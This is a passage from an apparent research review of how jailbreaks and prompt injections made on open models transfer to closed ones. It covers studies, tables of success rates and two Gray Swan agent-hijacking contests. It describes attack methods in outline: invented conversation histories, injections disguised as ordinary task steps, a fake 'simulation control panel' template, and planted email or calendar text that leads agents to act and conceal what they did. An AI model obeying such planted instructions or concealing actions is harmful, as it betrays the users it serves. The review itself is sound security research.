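| Llama-2-7B | Improved | 80.2% | 16.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 30% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Improved | 82% | 8% |

Better optimization raised the attack's success rate on both closed models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo remained far more vulnerable than GPT-4. Xu and colleagues' improved method also succeeded 6% of the time on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. These rates may be slightly too high, because the test set included the 25 requests the team used to make the suffix.

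Success rates also varied widely between individual suffixes. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and for suffixes optimized with GCG on Llama-3-8B, the success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. A study that tests only one suffix could easily report a rate well above or below the average.

Other researchers get higher success rates by making many suffixes. *SALSA* (2026) presents a generator that learns from successful suffixes and then quickly writes new ones. With up to 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 98% for an older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus. With the same number of tries, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on only 22% of requests to GPT-4o, and its performance there depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training examples.

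Transfer may also be easier in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to a Qwen model with weaker safeguards than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama. An attacker who makes suffixes on a small open model to use against a commercial flagship is usually working in the harder direction.

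In one small study, *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG suffixes made for Llama 2 succeeded more often on two closed models than on Llama 2 itself. The success rate was 9% on Llama 2, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. The study attributes this to weaknesses that the models share. But if the models were tested on the same requests, at least 8% of the requests failed on Llama 2 and succeeded on GPT-4, and shared weaknesses cannot explain those cases. GPT-4 may have answered some of the requests without the suffix, as it did for 8% of the requests in the 2023 study.

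### Suffixes against AI agents

The most informative test on recent closed models concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. In one case, a user asks who is invited to an event, and text planted in the calendar tells the agent to email a stranger. A program checks whether the agent sent the email, so the success rates don't depend on a person or an AI model judging the agent's reply.

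The team paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four settings, for a total of 80 task pairs. They ran GCG on the open model Qwen3-4B, placing optimized tokens both before and after the planted instruction. They optimized the tokens for one pair in the single-task version and across 18 training pairs in the universal version, so that an attacker using the universal tokens would not need to know what the user would ask.

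For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 task pairs on which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. They replayed the injections unchanged on seven other models. Each pair had four injections from separate searches, and the team ran each injection six times, for 480 runs per model and version.

| Model | Access to weights | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
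| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | Open | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Open | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attack lost some of its effect on larger Qwen models and nearly all of it on models from other companies. Size alone cannot explain the loss on other companies' models, because the largest Qwen models have almost 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate and still followed the injections more than a fifth of the time. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transfer.

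The optimized tokens may not explain all of the results within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, the planted instruction worked without them about 25% of the time in the Slack setting and 20% in banking. The transfer rates do not subtract this baseline, so the larger Qwen models may have obeyed some of the instructions anyway. This does not weaken the near-zero results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since including a baseline could only make the attack look stronger than it was.

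Hofer and colleagues selected pairs that worked on the surrogate, which favored the attacker and makes the low rates on closed models more striking. However, they used only one surrogate, whereas Zou's team used up to four, and they acknowledge that using several might improve transfer. They also cite a newer method, AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning to write suffixes and has achieved high success rates on several frontier models. The failure of GCG suffixes is therefore not evidence that every optimized suffix will fail.

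### Searching on the target itself

The same study tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search method that doesn't need access to the target's weights. One AI model writes candidate injections, the target agent responds to them, and another model scores the responses. TAP keeps the most promising candidates and asks the first model to improve them. Because TAP uses only the target's responses, the team could run it directly on GPT-5.

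| Target | Search | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Universal GCG | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Universal TAP | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | GCG injections replayed from open models | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 | Universal TAP, run on GPT-5 | 4.7% |

TAP worked on GPT-5, though its success rate was about a tenth of its rate on Qwen3-4B. This is method transfer, because the procedure carried over to the closed model even though GCG's finished injections did not. Comparing TAP with GCG on GPT-5 does not isolate the effect of fresh search versus replay, because the two methods also produce very different text.

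A rate of 4.7% per attempt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Universal TAP broke 24 of the 80 task pairs (30%) at least once in 24 attempts per pair, as the team ran four separate searches and tested each result six times. If the successes had been spread evenly, about 68% of the pairs would have broken at least once (1 − 0.953²⁴), but they were concentrated on a minority of pairs, where the average success rate was about 16%. None of the successes came from the travel setting, which the team had left out of the search, so the weaknesses TAP found in the kinds of task on which it had received feedback did not extend to a new kind.

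Different kinds of injection worked on the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that claimed authority and ordered it to abandon the user's task. GPT-5 usually ignored such orders. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like a normal part of the user's task, such as a payment detail on a bill. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more information before acting, which stopped many attacks. A team that studied only Qwen would have learned that an agent can be hijacked, but not much about what kind of text would hijack GPT-5.

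The result also depended on which model wrote the injections. Universal TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time against GPT-5 when GPT-5 also wrote the injections, and 0.4% of the time when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them. A team with a smaller budget might have used GPT-5-mini and concluded that the method does not transfer at all.

Hofer and colleagues found that gradients contributed little even on the open model. They replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random choices and kept everything else the same. In two of the four settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. The random version still needs the model's probabilities to decide which swap to keep, so it would not run on an ordinary commercial assistant. But for hijacking agents, the main advantage of open weights seems to be that attackers can score swaps exactly and with little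 compute.

### Products built on a known open model

In all of these experiments, the surrogate was at most a relative of the target. When a product is a fine-tuned version of an open model, that open model can itself be the surrogate. Companies often name the model they started from, and Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *One Leak Away*, give Replit and Phind, two companies with AI coding tools, as examples. Even if a company keeps the name secret, tests that only query the product can often identify the original model, with over 90% accuracy in some studies.

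Tan and colleagues simulated this situation with four open chat models. They fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics, and treated the resulting models as closed. Without an attack, these models still refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then made GCG suffixes on each ancestor and replayed them on its five descendants. The replay column below shows the share of all requests for which the suffix worked on both the ancestor and the descendant, averaged over the five descendants.

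| Ancestor | GCG on the ancestor | Replayed on descendants | GCG run directly on descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 24% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 41% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma-7B | 29% | 13% | 36% |

Between 38% and 70% of the suffixes that worked on the ancestor also worked on the average descendant (the second column of percentages divided by the first). That is far more than the few percent that worked when Hofer's team replayed successful injections on GPT-5 or Claude.

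Tan's team also developed a stronger attack. They trained simple classifiers on the ancestor's activations to recognize suffixes that tend to carry over, then used the classifiers to guide the search. This attack succeeded 54% to 69% of the time on the five descendants of Llama-2-7B. With a different surrogate, even the larger Llama 2 model, it succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. For this attack to work well, the surrogate had to be the model from which the target was made, not just one from the same family.

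The 54% to 69% range probably overstates what an outsider could do. The team labeled the classifiers' training examples by testing suffixes on models fine-tuned on the same five datasets as the targets, and a real attacker would not normally have a company's private data. The search also stopped once a suffix worked on both the ancestor and the target, so it used some feedback from the target and was not strict replay. The plain GCG rates of 12% to 24% are a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve with the ancestor alone.

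The targets were also research models with no filters or account monitoring, and each had received only one pass of fine-tuning. A company that trains its product for longer may make it less similar to the model it started from. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data helped only a little. With up to 2,000 of them, the stronger attack's success rate on one model derived from Llama 2 fell from nearly 60% but stayed above 42%.

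*Snare* (2026) reports a much larger drop. Suffixes that worked well on three open models failed completely on versions of the same models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But *Snare* also proposes a defense against suffix searches. If the fine-tuned versions contained that defense, their resistance would not carry over to a product fine-tuned for ordinary purposes.

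## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language and replayed on closed models

Machine-optimized suffixes are mostly gibberish, but many other jailbreaks are written in readable sentences. These may transfer better to other models. A gibberish suffix exploits how one model's weights happen to react to odd strings of tokens, whereas a readable jailbreak changes how the model interprets the request, for example by making it look like part of a play. Developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse similar requests, so two models may misread a request in the same way even if they react differently to gibberish.

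Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute failed transfers to the target model still recognizing the harmful intent. An added adversarial sequence draws the source model's focus away from the words that reveal what the user wants, but a different model still focuses on those words and refuses. The team concludes that such sequences overfit the source model's parameters. Instead of adding a sequence, their method changes some of the harmless wording to spread the model's focus more evenly over the request.

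On this account, even a readable jailbreak will fail if the target model detects its purpose where the source model did not. A more capable model might detect it more often.

### Seven attacks from one source model

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared token noise with readable prompts, using the open model Qwen3-8B as the source for both. They first studied 100 jailbreak attempts. In the 42 that succeeded, the model gave less weight to the harmful words in the request, as the 2025 explanation would predict, and more weight to harmful words in its own reasoning. Their method, AGR, trains a program to choose among ways of rewriting a prompt and rewards it for moving the model toward this pattern.

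Researchers took the jailbreak prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B and replayed them on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG, a suffix search method from 2023, produces strings of seemingly random tokens, while the other methods in the table produce mostly readable text.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Working prompts that carried over (o4-mini / Gemini) |
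|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 9% / 13% |
| AutoDAN | 43.3% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 37% / 34% |
| PAIR | 32.0% | 18.7% | 27.3% | 58% / 85% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.7% | 23.3% | 25.3% | 41% / 45% |
| H-CoT | 90.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 48% / 49% |
| AutoRAN | 90.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 56% / 58% |
| AGR | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 67% / 74% |

The last column is an estimate of the share of prompts working on Qwen3-8B that also worked on the closed model. It is calculated by dividing each published rate by the method's success rate on Qwen3-8B. The published rates are consistent with a set of 150 requests, and they appear to be shares of all 150, because 2.0% cannot be a share of the 32 GCG prompts that worked on Qwen3-8B.

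GCG ranks last on both measures, but the raw rates exaggerate how poorly its prompts transfer. AGR's rate on o4-mini is 32 times GCG's, while among prompts that worked on Qwen3-8B, AGR's were only about seven times as likely as GCG's to carry over. The rest of the gap exists because GCG rarely worked on Qwen3-8B.

The comparison doesn't include plain requests, so it has no direct control. The GCG row is a rough substitute, since a GCG prompt is the plain request followed by gibberish. The closed models answered only about a tenth of those prompts, so they would probably have answered few of the requests without a jailbreak. The judge was GPT-4, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 sampled responses.

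### The same attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a short, fluent phrase to each harmful request. The search is for phrases that produce any reply with the harmful meaning, rather than a reply with one exact opening. An improved version runs the search on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The team took its requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 300 requests. A keyword check screened out obvious refusals, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model judged the remaining replies.

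| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16.3% | 0% |
| Known human-written jailbreaks | 4.3% | 0% |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 31.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| New method, basic version | 44.3% | 1.7% |
| New method, improved version | 46.7% | 18.7% |

GPT-4.1 answered 16.3% of the requests without any attack, so TAP added 27 percentage points and the new method added 30. The human-written jailbreaks got fewer answers than the plain requests. These prompts had circulated publicly for years, and GPT-4.1 may have learned to associate them with harmful requests.

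On GPT-5, the improved version scored 18.7%, while the older methods all failed. This is evidence that readable jailbreaks still work, though a team that had tested only the older methods would have concluded otherwise. The 18.7% is slightly inflated because the team tried four settings on GPT-5 and reported the best. The other three scored 16.7%, 16.0% and 1.7%.

Lian and colleagues reached the models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked some attempts. They argue that in many of these cases GPT-5 had already begun to write a harmful answer. However, the error message they reproduce attributes the block to the prompt, so it does not show that the model had complied. The 18.7% is best read as a rate for GPT-5 behind Azure's filter, and the model alone might have done worse.

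### *JailBound* and the cost of fitting the source

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine closed models with prompts made on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. A fine-tuned model wrote each attack in mostly ordinary language, and an optimizer then altered part of the text, so the prompts are only partly readable. The test used 169 prompts, one for each sampled combination of risk, setting and attack type. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

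The optimizer produced two versions of each prompt. One was optimized for the strongest and most stable effect on Qwen2.5-14B, and the other for an effect that was sensitive to small changes.

| Model | Strongest version | Sensitive version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source) | 71.6% | 48.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
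| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |

The version that did better on the source model, Qwen2.5-14B, did worse on every other model, open or closed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest prompts may have overfitted that model, which would explain the result. An attacker who kept the version that scored highest on the open model would have picked the one that transferred worse.

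The team tested the unoptimized prompts only on open models, so the closed models have no baseline here either. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 21.4% of the unoptimized prompts, compared with 34.1% and 48.3% for the two optimized versions. Some of the 33% on GPT-5.1 may likewise come from the original wording rather than from the optimization on Qwen.

### Conversations found on gpt-oss-120b

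The highest rates on GPT-5 come from *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), which searched for whole conversations instead of single prompts. API customers can usually submit the earlier turns of a conversation along with the latest message, even if those turns never took place. The attack submits an invented conversation in which the harmful request looks like a natural next step.

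One AI model wrote the conversations, the target answered, and a judge scored the answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research, and a 5 means a detailed guide for a novice. The search then built on the highest-scoring conversations, with up to 100 attempts per request. It needed only the target's replies, so the team could also have run it directly on a closed model.

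The main source model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The team chose 50 HarmBench requests to represent a pool of 278. When asked directly, gpt-oss-120b gave no answers that scored 4 or higher. Under the attack, its answers scored 4 or higher for 90% of the requests and reached 5 for 72%.

The invented conversation explains only part of this. When the team sent just the final message of each successful conversation, 48% of the replies still scored at least 4. The rate for the original requests was 0%, so rewording them probably caused much of the increase. Putting the whole conversation into a single message raised the rate to 72%, and presenting it as separate turns raised it to 90%.

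The team then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Closed model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

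This is strict replay, and 70% on GPT-5 is a striking result for inputs that nobody had tuned on it. But that rate covers only the 40 conversations that had already earned the top score of 5 on the source model. The 28 successes cover at most 28 of the original 50 requests, so an attacker starting from those requests would have succeeded on at most 56%. Conversations also had to score 5 to be selected but only 4 to count as successes on the closed models. Seven of the 40 scored 5 on GPT-5.

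The judge is a bigger worry, because it was gpt-oss-120b itself. The search kept the conversations that this judge scored highest, so it would have favored any style of answer that the judge scores too highly. The same judge then scored the closed models' replies. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge that judge bias remains a limitation and leave checks by other judges and by people for future work.

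There are also small discrepancies in the numbers. If 72% of 50 requests reached a 5, that is 36 requests, but the team replayed 40 conversations, and the paper gives no explanation for the difference. The detailed scores for GPT-5 add up to 39 replies instead of 40. Neither discrepancy changes the result much, and with so few conversations the margin of error is wide anyway, from roughly 55% to 82% for GPT-5.

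The difference between Claude and the other models is more reliable. The same judge scored all five models on the same conversations, so the selection helped the attack equally on each. Most of Claude's replies were complete refusals, which are hard for a judge to misread. The Claude models also had the lowest rates in *JailBound*, which used different prompts and a different judge. Rodríguez Béjar's team credits Anthropic's safety training, but it tested Claude only through the API, so a filter could have contributed.

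### OpenAI's open model as a stand-in for its closed ones

A developer's open and closed models might share weaknesses because the same company trained both. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods informed by o3 and other internal models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the two open models resist jailbreaks about as well as the closed o4-mini but are worse than it at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's.

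Testing whether jailbreaks transfer better between models from the same developer requires attacking the same target with jailbreaks developed on several source models. *ContextualJailbreak* did this among open models.

| Source of the conversations | Success on gpt-oss-120b | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 72% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | – | 82% |
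| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 8% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 16% | – |

Each gpt-oss model was by far the best source of conversations for attacking the other. Conversations from Llama worked better on Qwen3-8B than those from gpt-oss-120b, so the gpt-oss-120b conversations were not stronger in general. But OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models together as one family, and GPT-5 may be much less closely related to them.

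The advantage no longer appears on the closed models. The conversations from gpt-oss-120b succeeded as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, and they earned the top score slightly more often on Gemini. That doesn't rule out an advantage, because Gemini might be easier to jailbreak regardless of which model the conversations come from. To check, the team would have needed to replay conversations from Llama or Qwen on GPT-5 as well.

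*JailBound* tested transfer more broadly, using a Qwen model as the source. Its prompts succeeded on average 48% of the time on ten other Qwen models of various sizes and generations and 46% of the time on 26 open models from other families, so sharing a developer with the source model made almost no difference.

*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reported results more favorable to attackers, using models that also accept images. The team paired closed models from Qwen and GLM with open models from the same developers, and attacks transferred better within these pairs than within random ones. The set also paired GPT-4o with MiniGPT-4, which OpenAI did not make, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the developer. Together, the studies support using a closely related open model as a surrogate, but they give no reason to assume that gpt-oss-120b is a better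 surrogate for GPT-5 than another strong open model.

### Why the rates differ so much

Readable or partly readable jailbreaks made on open models succeed on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 between 0% and 70% of the time, depending on the study.

| Study | Source | Prompts | Judge | Rates on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Niu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, apparently 150 requests | GPT-4 | o4-mini 64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% |
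| Lian and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | HarmBench, apparently 300 requests | Keywords, then a fine-tuned Llama 2 | GPT-4.1 47%, GPT-5 19% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 169 of their own | Octopus-SEval-14B | GPT-5.1 33% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 40 proven conversations from HarmBench requests | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%, GPT-4o-mini 90%, Gemini 3 Flash 70% |

The choice of test requests alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Wu's team ran its attack on several benchmarks with the same model and judge. Attacks optimized for the strongest effect on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 37% of the time on JailbreakBench, 56% on HarmBench, 62% on AdvBench and 72% on the team's own prompts. AdvBench dates from 2023, and its blunt requests worked less than 1% of the time when sent as written. An old benchmark like this can make a model look very safe before an attack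 and very weak after it, because developers have had years to train against the familiar wording.

Judging matters most when a study relies on partial answers. Requiring a score of 5 instead of 4 cuts the *ContextualJailbreak* success rate on GPT-5 from 70% to 17.5%, close to the 18.7% that Lian's team reported. The two teams used different attacks and scoring rules, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows how much of the gap a stricter definition of success could remove. In *JailBound*'s tests of its own optimizer, adding a second judge lowered the success rate on the source model by only about two percentage points at most.

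Selection also raises the success rate, as a lenient judge would. The 70% excludes requests for which the search found no top-scoring conversation, while the rates from Lin and Niu's team appear to count every request, including those where the source yielded nothing to replay.

On these figures, newer versions of a model are not always harder to break. Lian's team found GPT-5 far more resistant than GPT-4.1, while Wu's team found GPT-5.1 slightly less resistant than GPT-4.1. Azure's filter and the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could each explain part of the disagreement. Separating these causes would require sending one fixed set of prompts, along with the plain requests, to all three models through the same service and having the same judge score the replies.

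## Prompt injection contests that tested attacks across open and closed agents

Most of the studies so far tested attacks that one research team had developed on open models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, collected a much broader set of attacks by running two public contests in which people tried to hijack AI agents for prize money. Participants directly attacked both open and closed models in the same scenarios, so the organizers could test whether attacks that worked on closed models also worked on open ones, and vice versa.

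### The 2025 contest

Gray Swan ran the first contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents powered by 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.5%. In one scenario, participants had to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records by typing messages to it, much as in a jailbreak. In others, they planted instructions in data the agent would read, such as a log file. Planted instructions had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for typed ones. Both rates are higher than the overall 3.5%, so they must leave out many failed attempts.

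Gray Swan (2025) published the attack success rate per attempt for each model but withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request. These are some of the named models.

| Model | Access to weights | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | Closed | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| Command R | Open | 103,121 | 3.72% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 72,599 | 4.23% |
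| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | Open | 65,599 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 76,228 | 6.49% |

The three most vulnerable models in the contest were open, and the three most resistant were all versions of Claude, which is closed. But the open model Command R resisted attacks slightly better than the closed model o3-mini.

The organizers then took up to five successful attacks for each model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. Attacks that had worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. One reusable attack template worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three closed Gemini models, but in only 33% on the open Command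 R and Llama 3.3 70B.

### How the second contest worked

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a second contest that allowed only planted instructions. It had 464 participants, 41 scenarios and 13 models. Nine of the models were closed: three from the Claude 4.5 family, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite. The four open models were Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection.

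Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Other scenarios involved coding agents and agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

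In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored the agent's reply to the user. The judge's criteria always included concealment, so an attack failed if the reply hinted at the planted instruction or the harmful action.

The concealment rule lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of replies passed the second test and the overall rate was 0.5%, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. A company worried about an agent deleting files would care more about the 2%, because the damage occurs even if the agent reports it.

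Gray Swan hid the models' names behind aliases that differed for each participant, so that people could not concentrate on a famous target. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates for each model are calculated per attempt.

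Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest and advised on its design. Several other developers of tested models also took part. Gray Swan hosted the contest and wrote the paper. The programmatic checks left little room for favoritism, but the companies' role is still relevant because the choice of scenarios can affect which models do well.

### Re-running 2,679 successful attacks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario. They ran these 2,679 attacks once on each of the 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. For models that cannot read images, they left out the screenshot scenarios and ran the remaining 2,449 attacks.

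| Model | Access to weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

Whether a model is open or closed does not reliably predict its place in this table. Nova 1 Premier, a closed model, was about as exposed as the open Qwen3 VL, and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro was more exposed than either version of the open Kimi K2. The gap between Nova and Claude Opus 4.5, which is also closed, is far larger than the gap between Nova and any open model listed. Models from the same company also differed, with Gemini 3 Pro falling to about a third as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher who used an injection's success on Qwen3 VL to report its likely effect on "commercial models"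 would be roughly right about some products and wrong by a factor of 20 about others.

Attack success rates were much higher in the re-run than in the contest, rising from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. The contest rates count every attempt, including participants' early failures, while the re-run used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Both models' rates rose about fivefold, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

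The re-run rates also depend on which models the attacks came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 of only 44, because participants had found so few that worked on Opus. Most of the attacks in the set were therefore found on weaker models. Based on how attacks from each source performed, the success rate on Opus 4.5 would have been at least 5% if the set had included the same number from each of the 13 models.

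The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be near 99%, so the successes were probably concentrated in certain scenarios, as in Hofer's test of GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%.

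### Attacks from robust models traveled further

Dziemian and colleagues also broke down the results by the model on which each attack had originally worked. Part of this matrix appears below.

| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | 12–69% |
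| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Of the 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL, at most one worked on Opus 4.5 and between two and four worked on Sonnet 4.5. The machine-optimized injections that Hofer's team took from a much smaller Qwen model and replayed on Sonnet 4.5 did about as badly, so human-written attacks had no clear advantage there. By contrast, the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the contest, concludes in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that attacks on robust models were especially likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around."

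Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks that fail on better-trained models. The contest did not test this explanation directly, and two other causes could explain part of the pattern.

One is the choice of scenarios. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios, so its 44 attacks come from at most 17 scenarios, counting the four from the pilot. Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks must come from at least 31, because each scenario could contribute no more than nine. If the scenarios in which Opus failed were the easiest ones, attacks from them would do well on any model.

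The first contest helps rule this out as the full explanation. Participants broke every model in every scenario, and the 4,700 attacks are close to the maximum of 4,840 at five per model and scenario. Each model's attacks therefore covered nearly the same scenarios, but attacks found on robust models still tended to transfer better.

The other possible cause is that participants reused ideas across models. Someone might have developed an attack on a weaker model and then refined it until it worked on Opus 4.5. Such an attack would naturally work on the weaker model too. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated the transfer rates. It would inflate them most for attacks on the models that participants broke last, which were probably the robust ones.

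The asymmetry is a problem for researchers who work only with open models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the strongest closed models, but this was little evidence that those models were secure, since participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly did find ways to hijack it. A team limited to Qwen3 VL would have missed nearly all of those attacks. It could have learned much more about Nova 1 Premier, which was about as vulnerable overall as Qwen3 VL.

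### One template and 27 strategies

The contest's most widely reusable attack presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a control panel, so that the agent treated the planted text as privileged instructions. With minor wording changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) calls it a universal attack and a sign of a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. But all 63 successful versions came from one participant, so the attack's reach partly reflects that person's persistence. Other participants' templates might have worked as widely if they had been tried in as many places.

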